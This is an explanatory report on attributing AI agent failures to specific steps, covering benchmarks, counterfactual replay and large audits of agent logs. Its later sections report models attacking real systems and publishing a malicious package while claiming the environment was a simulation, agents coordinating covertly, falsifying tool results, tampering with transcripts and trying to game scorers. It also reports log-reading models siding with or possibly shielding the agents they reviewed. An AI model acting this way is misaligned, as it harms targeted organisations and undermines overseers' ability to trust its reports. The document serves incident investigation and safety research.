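A playback of Tuesday's refund shows all five steps, but an investigator still has to work out which one caused the failure. Researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Here it is step 3, where the model read the timeout and chose to pay again. The timeout itself came earlier, at step 2, but the agent didn't cause it. The second payment went out at step 4, and the mistake is visible only in the payment service's ledger.

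In longer runs, the first visible sign of a failure may come well after the step that caused it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to count the films shared by two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another compared the two lists and missed *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table. The wrong total, five films instead of six, appeared at step 19. Someone working back from the wrong answer would look first at step 19, which only repeated the count.

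*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steps by whether they introduce an error, pass it on or expose it. A separate label marks errors that a later step repaired, since a harmless mistake shouldn't be blamed for the failure. Another covers actions the agent should have taken but didn't, such as looking up order 1057 in the ledger before paying again. A missing action has no step number, so the decisive step has to be whatever the agent did instead.

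### When no single step fits the definition

The definition assumes that correcting one step would have prevented the failure. If the refund agent picks the wrong bank account at step 4 and the wrong amount at step 9, correcting either error alone still leaves a wrong refund, so no step meets the definition.

A different problem arises when a check fails to catch an earlier error. Suppose the agent misreads the order number at step 2, then compares the order with the customer's request at step 8 and misses the mismatch. Correcting either step would make the run succeed. Under the definition, step 2 caused the failure because it came first, but the shop may gain more by fixing the check, which could catch other mistakes too.

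Whether a step counts as the cause can also depend on which correction the investigator considers. If Tuesday's first payment was still in transit at step 3, a lookup would not have found it, and the agent might have paid again. Waiting an hour before the lookup would have prevented the second payment.

The definition also covers only one run. If Monday's note led to the decision at step 3, the error began in an earlier run, and correcting Tuesday's steps would leave the note in memory for Wednesday's run.

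### Reading the log

The easiest way to find the decisive step is to have a language model read the log and identify it. This is usually tested on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. An algorithm generated some of the groups, and people built the rest. Several annotators read each log, marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, and settled disagreements by discussion. Early accuracy in identifying the step was low. Shah gives a best result of about 14%, and *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites results below 10%.

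The task was difficult partly because models lost count of the steps in the log. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built groups rose from 6% to 24%.

The answer key caused some of the apparent errors too. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and doubted the marked step in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own mistakes. In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of these, an agent told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5's answer matched the key in 53% of the other 15 runs but only 7% of the doubtful ones. However, the reviewers had compared the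 key with the models' answers before sorting the runs, which may have made labels that differed from those answers look more doubtful.

Later methods do much better. DeFA, built by Deng and colleagues, uses a model to map which steps used the results of which earlier ones. The model then flags suspicious steps, traces their effects and judges which correction would have made the run succeed. The table compares DeFA with a single reading of the whole log, using the model GLM-5.2 for both.

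| | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step | Who&When Pro: within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

*Who&When Pro* is a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replayed successful runs exactly up to some point and then inserted an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. The label therefore comes from how they made the run rather than from an annotator's opinion.

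A single reading scores 52 points higher on the newer benchmark than on the older one, a bigger difference than DeFA makes on either. Inserted errors may be easier to spot because the steps before them come from a run that worked, while real failed runs are often untidy from the start. The 80.3% also comes from 300 text-only runs that Deng and colleagues selected, and in both benchmarks the model is told that the run failed and has to name one step. An auditor checking a night's refunds doesn't know which runs failed or how many errors each contains.

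On the older benchmark, DeFA's advantage nearly disappears if an answer within three steps counts as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single reading scored slightly higher by that measure, 72.8% to 69.0%. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may not need the more elaborate method.

The decisive step is also much harder to find in runs by hand-built groups, which the overall score doesn't show. One method found it in only 29% of those runs, compared with 52% of runs by generated groups.

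SIRCA starts from a user's complaint and works backwards. Complaints are a good starting point when they exist, but customers rarely report errors in their favor, such as being paid twice. For runs without a complaint, SIRCA writes a substitute from what is known about the failure. Jiang and colleagues report that SIRCA beat the strongest competing method by 37% on the generated groups and 14% on the hand-built ones. These are relative gains, so an improvement from 30% to 41% would count as 37%.

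All of these methods infer a cause from a record of what happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader of such a record can't tell a cause from something that merely accompanies failures. It cites a catalogue of agent failures, which reports that poor checking was also common in successful runs. A model that reads only a failed run may identify the missing check as the cause, even though many runs without one succeed.

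SIRCA does consider possible repairs, but a model judges, without running them, whether they would have worked. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that an edited transcript can't show whether an agent would have carried a wrong fact forward or recovered from it. To find that out, someone has to let the agent continue after the edit.

### Comparing continuations

Counterfactual replay means restarting a run from a recorded point with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. To test step *k*, a developer does the following:

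1. Restore the agent's input and its surroundings to their state just before step *k*.
2. Let the agent continue from there many times with nothing changed.
3. Replace the action at step *k*, or change something the agent read, and let it continue the same number of times.
4. Compare the shares of continuations that fail.

The shop could use this to find out whether Monday's note mattered. The developer restores the run to just before step 3, with a test copy of the payment service, and lets the agent continue 40 times with the note in its input and 40 times without it. Suppose the agent pays twice in 36 of the runs with the note and 10 of the runs without it. The failure rates are 0.90 and 0.25, a difference of 0.65.

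Another 80 continuations would give slightly different numbers. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.90 × 0.10/40 + 0.25 × 0.75/40) ≈ 0.083.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.49 to 0.81. The note therefore made a double payment much more likely, though the size of the effect is uncertain. With a quarter as many continuations, the interval would be twice as wide.

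The agent also pays twice a quarter of the time without the note, so the result doesn't prove that the note caused Tuesday's double payment. If the note never prevents a double payment, about 72% of the double payments made with it present would not have happened without it ((0.90 − 0.25)/0.90). Deleting the note would make double payments much less common but wouldn't make the agent safe.

A single replay is much weaker evidence. If an agent fails 60% of the time, one replay after a useless correction will still succeed 40% of the time, and the correction will appear to have worked.

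Testing every step this way takes a lot of computation. In a run of 100 steps, a continuation lasts about 50 steps on average, so running 80 continuations from each step takes about 400,000 steps, 4,000 times as many as the original run. Testing so many steps also produces false positives, since about five of the 100 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no step mattered.

Developers can reduce the number of tests by having a model read the log first, then testing only the few steps it flags as likely causes. They can also use binary search. In a 100-step run, the developer restores the run at step 50 and checks whether the agent still usually succeeds from there. If it does, the run went wrong later, and the next test starts at step 75. Seven rounds are enough to find the step, but only if the failure rate jumps at one point and stays high.

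Often, no single step can be identified as the cause of a failure. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a point partway through a run with the chance from the start, using small models on tasks such as refunds, calendars and inventory. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a point after which failure became much more likely. In five, the agent was already likely to fail at the start, so no step in the run caused the failure. The other seven were too unstable to classify.

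Replay can also produce labels for training a model to find the faulty step from the log alone. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures that its developers had labelled through replay and inserted faults. On Who&When, it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18%.

### Redrawing one decision

A developer who doesn't know the right action can have the model choose again. Shah's Causal Agent Replay, from June 2026, keeps the recorded actions before step *k*, has the model make that step's decision again and lets the run continue. If the failures mostly disappear, the original decision probably mattered.

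However, the model also makes every decision after the redrawn step again. Suppose an agent greets the customer at step 1, decides whether to retry a payment at step 2 and writes a summary at step 3. The retry decision goes wrong 40% of the time, and it went wrong in the recorded run. Redrawing step 2 cuts the failure rate from 100% to 40%. Redrawing the greeting has the same effect, because the agent then makes the retry decision again. Redrawing the summary changes nothing, because the second payment has already gone out.

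Shah picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2. Who&When instead picks the earliest step at which a correction would have worked. For the agent that misread an order number at step 2 and missed the mismatch at step 8, Who&When's definition gives step 2, but Shah's rule would probably give step 8. A tool that uses one definition can therefore disagree with a benchmark that uses the other without either being wrong.

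Redrawing one step at a time also works badly when mistakes cause a failure jointly. Suppose a refund fails only if the agent misreads the order and the check misses the error, and each mistake happens 30% of the time when its step is redrawn. With both original mistakes in place, failure is certain. Redrawing either step alone cuts the failure rate to 30%, so each mistake seems to account for 70 percentage points of the failure rate. Those contributions add up to 140 points, but the original failure rate was only 100%.

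Shah divides the effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The calculation starts with both steps redrawn, which gives a 9% failure rate (0.3 × 0.3), and puts the original mistakes back one at a time. Whichever is restored first raises the rate from 9% to 30%, and the other raises it to 100%. Each mistake's share is its average increase over the two orders, (21 + 70)/2 = 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 91. On an artificial case with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two mistakes and almost nothing for an irrelevant third step.

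The same calculation can divide the blame between two errors when either alone would cause the failure and correcting just one has no effect. But the number of combinations doubles with every step, so for longer runs the program samples them at random.

Because a model may answer the same input differently, Shah reports failure rates with confidence intervals instead of single outcomes. So far, the method has found known causes only in small artificial examples. The demonstrations used simulated tools, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects.

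### Trying out a repair

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, tests a diagnosis by trying a fix. A model divides a failed run into attempts, names a likely mistake in each and writes a correction, usually a clearer instruction from the lead agent or a revised plan. DoVer then restores the run at the point of the mistake, inserts the correction and reruns the agents from there three times.

The logs published with Who&When contained the agents' messages but not the saved state needed to restart them, so the researchers ran the tasks again with GPT-4o, now an old model, and saved a checkpoint at every step. The corrected runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on web research tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on easier web research tasks and 49.0% on mathematics problems. Two methods that criticised the final answer and tried to improve it fixed none of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When.

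DoVer counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the correction at least twice but make little progress.

| Tasks | Corrections tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks in Who&When | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
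| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Most of the harder cases were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. In one, DoVer told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

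Three continuations reduce the influence of luck but don't remove it. If the agents would have succeeded from that point 30% of the time anyway, a useless correction would still pass the two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time. DoVer compares the corrected runs with the original failure, but a set of uncorrected continuations would be a better comparison. A refuted diagnosis may still be right, because if the run contained two errors that were each enough to cause the failure, correcting one would leave it failing.

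*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to revise the diagnosis. The system suggests a faulty step, replays the run with a correction for that fault, and uses a change from failure to success as evidence for its final answer. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model on all four benchmarks tested, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls.

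According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT sets the temperature to zero for its replays, which reduces randomness but doesn't eliminate it on a hosted model. It also includes two controls, run at a temperature of 0.2. One uses a placebo message with no real repair, and the other puts the repair at the wrong step. The controls are useful because almost any interruption might make an agent reconsider. If "please continue carefully" fixes as many runs as the correction does, the diagnosis has little support.

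The content of the correction matters too. Telling the film-counting agents that the answer is six would fix their run at almost any step, so it would reveal nothing about step 16. *CausalFlow* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest change to a step that makes the run succeed when the later steps are run again.

A fix can work without anyone finding the cause. A payment tool that refuses a second payment stops the duplicate whether or not Monday's note caused it, and the shop could test this fix with Chawla and Koul's cut-point replay. But the fix leaves the note in place for the supplier agent, whose payments may go through another tool.

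### Restoring the same state

All of these experiments depend on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20% did. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. When they restored that position too, the differences disappeared.

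To detect a fault like this, the developer needs to compare an unedited replay with the original run. Comparing the copies with each other would have missed it because they all shared it, and checking only the final result would have missed it because the result was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no attribution method that reports how closely an unedited replay matches the original run, and the methods that don't include Causal Agent Replay, DoVer and REFLECT. Differences between the replay and the original don't necessarily invalidate a comparison of edited and unedited continuations, provided that both start from the same restored state. But the answer may then apply to a slightly different situation from the one under investigation.

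Editing the history can also create a mismatch. If the developer deletes the first payment from the refund agent's transcript, the payment is still in the ledger, which puts the agent in a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the payment's full effect, the developer has to restart from before it and let both the history and the ledger develop from there.

### Anthropic's edited transcripts

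In July 2026, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In their written reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, and the company concluded that they had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of the exercise. It later tested that explanation by changing the evidence in the transcripts.

For the PyPI incident, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 at action 58, before it had done any harm, and at action 67, just before it committed to publishing the malicious package. They added details, such as certificate information, that made the environment look either more real or more obviously fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

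Evidence against the simulation did little to hold the model back, which suggests that belief in the simulation was not why it acted. At action 67, as described earlier, signs of a real system changed what the model said but hardly changed what it did. At action 58, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw. Fake-looking details made it less likely to say that its target might be real, but made no clear difference to its actions either. In one continuation, it wrote that the package index looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

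The model dropped its original plan only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Suspecting that the target was real was not enough. The company withdrew its July explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Adding a registration record for a years-old business only reduced the share of continuations in which the model acted against the site from 69% to about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and nearly all of those actions only read from the site without changing anything. An explicit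 prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model's stated reason, that it had permission, does seem to have affected what it did.

The third case shows how a single transcript can make a rare outcome look typical. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of continuations. The good outcome was therefore mostly luck, though the name did matter, because the model never stopped when researchers replaced it with an invented one.

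These experiments share the limits of Anthropic's replays described earlier, including that the misconduct was left in the transcript and that language models did the grading. In the longer continuations, another Claude model also wrote the tool results, which may not have resembled what the real systems would have returned. None of the figures estimates how often a model would misbehave in a fresh run.

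### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning can affect what a model does next, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. Anthropic showed this by writing the beginning of the research model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time when Anthropic wrote that the company was real, and never stopped when Anthropic wrote that the internet was simulated. A neutral opening also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect came from the interruption itself. Because the researchers wrote these openings, the experiment doesn't show that the model's own reasoning had the same influence during the incident.

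Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to access the company's system. When researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company, the model admitted every time that it had no permission. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might do harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. The questions probably prompted at least some of these answers, which are therefore weak evidence about the original decision.

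Anthropic also used tools that translate the numerical activity inside Mythos 5 into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, one tool produced descriptions suggesting that they were real. The tool can invent descriptions, and Anthropic treats these cases as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

Still, Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling or internal measurements, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is reasonable when the goal is to learn what a model was attempting, which plans it considered and what it had noticed. To find the cause of an action, it is better to treat the reasoning as a source of explanations to test. Opus 4.7's claim to have permission passed such a test as an explanation for its action, but Mythos 5's references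 to a simulation largely failed.

In the refund case, the model's reasoning at step 3 might include the sentence "The payment failed, so I will send it again" and not mention Monday's note. But the reasoning can omit a note that affected the decision, or mention one that didn't. The counts of double payments, 36 with the note and 10 without it, are better evidence of the note's effect. The quoted sentence still suggests a second experiment, in which the developer changes "timeout" to "timeout, request may still be in progress" and counts the double payments again.

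## What large audits of agent logs found and missed

Replays and edited transcripts are useful once somebody knows which run failed. In July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic wanted to find out whether its own models had reached the internet from a sealed test environment in any run.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, and found three incidents. To save time, it used an agentic search, in which a model decides where to look next. Anthropic later said this search missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. The company noticed the batch in August, while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. The batch contained a fourth incident, the break-in from January.

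The review missed the January run because it was never among the 141,006 runs under review, so rechecking a sample of them could not have revealed the gap. To find a missing run, an auditor has to compare the list of transcripts with a record kept for another purpose. The shop, for instance, could check its stored transcripts against the model provider's bills. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which periods, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. It also asked whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not.

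After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and helper agents. Software first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). It did this by matching patterns of text, which takes little computing power even on hundreds of millions of files. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

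Finding the four known incidents again is a fairly weak test of the search. A search that misses three in ten such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 24%), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A real case also has to pass both stages, so if the first keeps 95% of real cases and the second correctly flags 90% of those, the whole search finds 85.5%. The first stage could miss a case if, for example, the harness had shortened a long tool result and removed the only web address.

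A search for break-ins might also miss lesser incidents, such as an agent filling in an ordinary form on a real website, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the police tip. Some runs may not be in the company's files, because an outside tester who runs the agent may hold the only full log. Anthropic mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

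### Rare events and false alarms

The four incidents involved seven runs in total. Suppose the second stage recognises all seven but also flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts. That sounds accurate, but 0.1% of 9.2 million is 9,200 false flags. At ten minutes each, one person would need about nine months of full-time work to read them. Only 7 of the 9,207 flags would be real:

7 / (7 + 9,200) ≈ 0.08%

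The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False flags | Flags to read for each real run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92,000 | about 13,100 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | about 1,300 |
| 0.01% | 920 | about 130 |
| 0.0001% | 9 | about 2 |

Without the first stage, a reader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 481,000 transcripts, which would take one person 40 years to check.

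A second check on the flagged cases also reduces false flags. If it wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones, 9,200 false flags become 92. But this holds only if the two checks err independently, which copies of one model seldom do. Each extra check also discards some real cases. An auditor can instead have the model score each case by severity, then read the most severe first and stop when the cases become trivial. This limits the reading, but the auditor will miss any serious case that the model scored as minor.

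The same outside partner had built all of the evaluations in which the four incidents occurred, so closely reading only that partner's runs would have found them much faster. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but those runs are a sensible place to begin the next search.

### When the list of flags is missing

A monitor that runs continuously should make such searches easier because it leaves a list of suspicious cases. Anthropic had no such list for its contractors' chats because the setting that switched off the safety classifiers had also switched off the logging. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in these chats.

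Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could reconstruct the list. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmful and harmless uses.

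Knowing who had sent each message cut the reading by about 95%, which is a good reason to record senders. But the red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention. According to The Next Web, the risk report concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors. Even if 35 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time.

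Reading flagged transcripts also can't show how many harmful ones the model failed to flag. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. Its first risk report, in February, had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so this problem too began with an incomplete list of places to look.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of OpenAI's July incident knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, but they had to reconstruct what more than a thousand agents had done together. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company had agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions.

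On the first visit, at the end of July, Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. In their first draft, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, when it provided a much broader set. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million board entries.

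The number of entries overstates how much the agents communicated. The board was part of a shared store of software packages, where each entry could hold only a short text. To share a file, an agent had to break it into hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. They also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine 18.8 million other entries in the same part of the store. Most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on their tests, but they didn't look like messages.

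### Matching messages to runs

A message on the board shows what an agent posted, but not why. The reason may be in that agent's transcript, just before the tool call that posted the message. The same text should appear in a tool result in the transcript of any agent that read the message. That agent's next actions show whether the message had any effect. An investigator can match the text in all three places to follow an assignment from the agent that gave it to the agent that carried it out.

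To do this for many messages at once, the investigators had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pick out the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each stretch of transcript, and briefly summarize what each meant in context. They then matched the written messages with the read ones. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the board contained. Some were probably duplicates, but the investigators think a larger share were messages that agents had tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. The transcripts included these failed attempts, while the board held only the messages that arrived, much like the refund agent's tool calls and the payment service's ledger.

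Reading the available transcripts can't reveal whether others are missing, so the investigators started from the board. They drew 100 random messages and had an analysis agent search for the writer of each. They first ran this test on the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25%. Allowing for messages the search had missed, it estimated that the set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

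The way OpenAI had chosen those transcripts explains much of the shortfall. It had searched for keywords linked to known steps of the intrusion, such as the names of services the agents had broken into. Such a search mainly finds agents that did what the company already knew about. For the last visit, OpenAI instead took every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, which gave 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set.

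With the broader set, the investigators corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was a phase of some large project, but it was an agent's name and usually referred to the newcomer that organised much of the work. They did not discover until the last visit that agents had falsified some of the records.

Wijk and colleagues then repeated the test with 100 new messages. For 93 of them, the analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. For another six, it found only the agent responsible, or an agent whose script had probably posted the message. They conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity.

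A sample of 100 messages gives only rough estimates. If 99 of the 100 have a known writer, the 95% confidence interval for the whole board runs from about 94.5% to nearly 100%. For the 93 with a known action, it runs from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate put the activity lost when agents' environments reset at 3–4%, which is consistent with these ranges. The sample also covers only the main board. OpenAI thinks that board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages within the package store, but the agents also passed files to each other through outside services. The test would also miss any agent that joined the attack without posting a message.

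### Missing and false records

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the run. When an agent's container reset, its most recent actions disappeared from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had been through such a reset, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending.

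Other transcripts ended too early. Three sampled messages appeared on the board half an hour, two hours and about three and a half hours after their writers' transcripts stopped. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them, but they don't know which. Nobody knows what those agents would have submitted as final answers.

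The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for single actions. To put events in order, the investigators looked for places where an agent happened to see the time, such as in a reply from a website, and assumed the actions in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at action 200 and 14:30 at action 260, they would place action 220 at 14:10. But if action 201 had taken 20 minutes, action 220 would have come at about 14:23.

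They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is little guide to accuracy in long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to show how the attack grew hour by hour, but not always accurate enough to determine which of two agents discovered something first.

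Over 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false tool results. The investigators found only small, easily spotted ones, but they can't rule out subtler ones. They also saw agents try and fail to change or delete messages on the board. However, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days, so they couldn't check whether any agent had used those rights to edit the board.

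The most serious gap was that the investigators couldn't query the main model. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident, which ruled out counterfactual replay, a method Anthropic used on its own incidents. The agents' stated reasons for attacking Hugging Face therefore remain untested.

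The target's records of an attack can fill some gaps, but they rarely explain motives. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's July article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The article describes the agents as trying to steal test solutions, but the board and the transcripts later showed that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

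### AI systems as log readers

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 32 working years to read all 1,300. On the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to get through that much text in a little over three minutes. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript, and OpenAI provided it free.

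GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of text, the model listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Analysis agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from some sweeps, so they often had to trust the agents' conclusions.

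The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up the differences it described between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for tampering missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. A sweep for agents that thought of alerting a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were genuine.

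The wording of a question could also change the answer. At least 20% of the agents clearly showed interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition, compared with earlier estimates of around 50% under a looser one. Some findings, including that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, come from sweeps of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent may have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved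 the change. Anthropic's offline monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

This bias may come from the transcripts themselves. They describe events in the agent's own words and include justifications for most of its actions, so a model that reads millions of tokens of them may come to share the agent's assumptions. One precaution is to have the model first judge the actions with the written reasoning removed, then judge the full transcript, and compare the two judgments.

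Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out deliberate deception either. The model that read the logs was one of those involved in the attack, and during the incident its copies had worked with other agents on things they knew weren't allowed. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

A second search of the logs helps to estimate how many cases the first one missed. Suppose one search finds 60 runs in which an agent used a stolen password, another finds 50, and 40 appear in both. The second search found two thirds of the first search's cases, so if the two are independent, it probably found two thirds of all cases, which makes about 75 in total (50 ÷ 2/3). If two copies of the same model did the searches, their findings would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

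The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful summaries. But they say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI readers. They tried to spot-check the agents' work by hand, and better instructions improved it somewhat. Their broad findings, such as the number of agents on the board, can be checked against two separate sets of records. The anecdotes are less certain, because an analysis agent usually selected and summarised them, and the investigators could not always read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

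### Who should investigate

OpenAI also did its own investigation of the incident. In July it promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. Its 37-page technical report came out on 26 August alongside the outside team's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside team's findings partly informed OpenAI's report, but the team didn't see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

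In July, METR had set out what it thought a proper inquiry would need. According to The Decoder, METR said companies should keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies. The table compares the access METR asked for with what OpenAI gave it and with the terms Anthropic agreed to for its own four incidents.

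| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can extend |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the environments to recreate them | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Models | Ability to run all those involved | No access to the main one | Under discussion in July |
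| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

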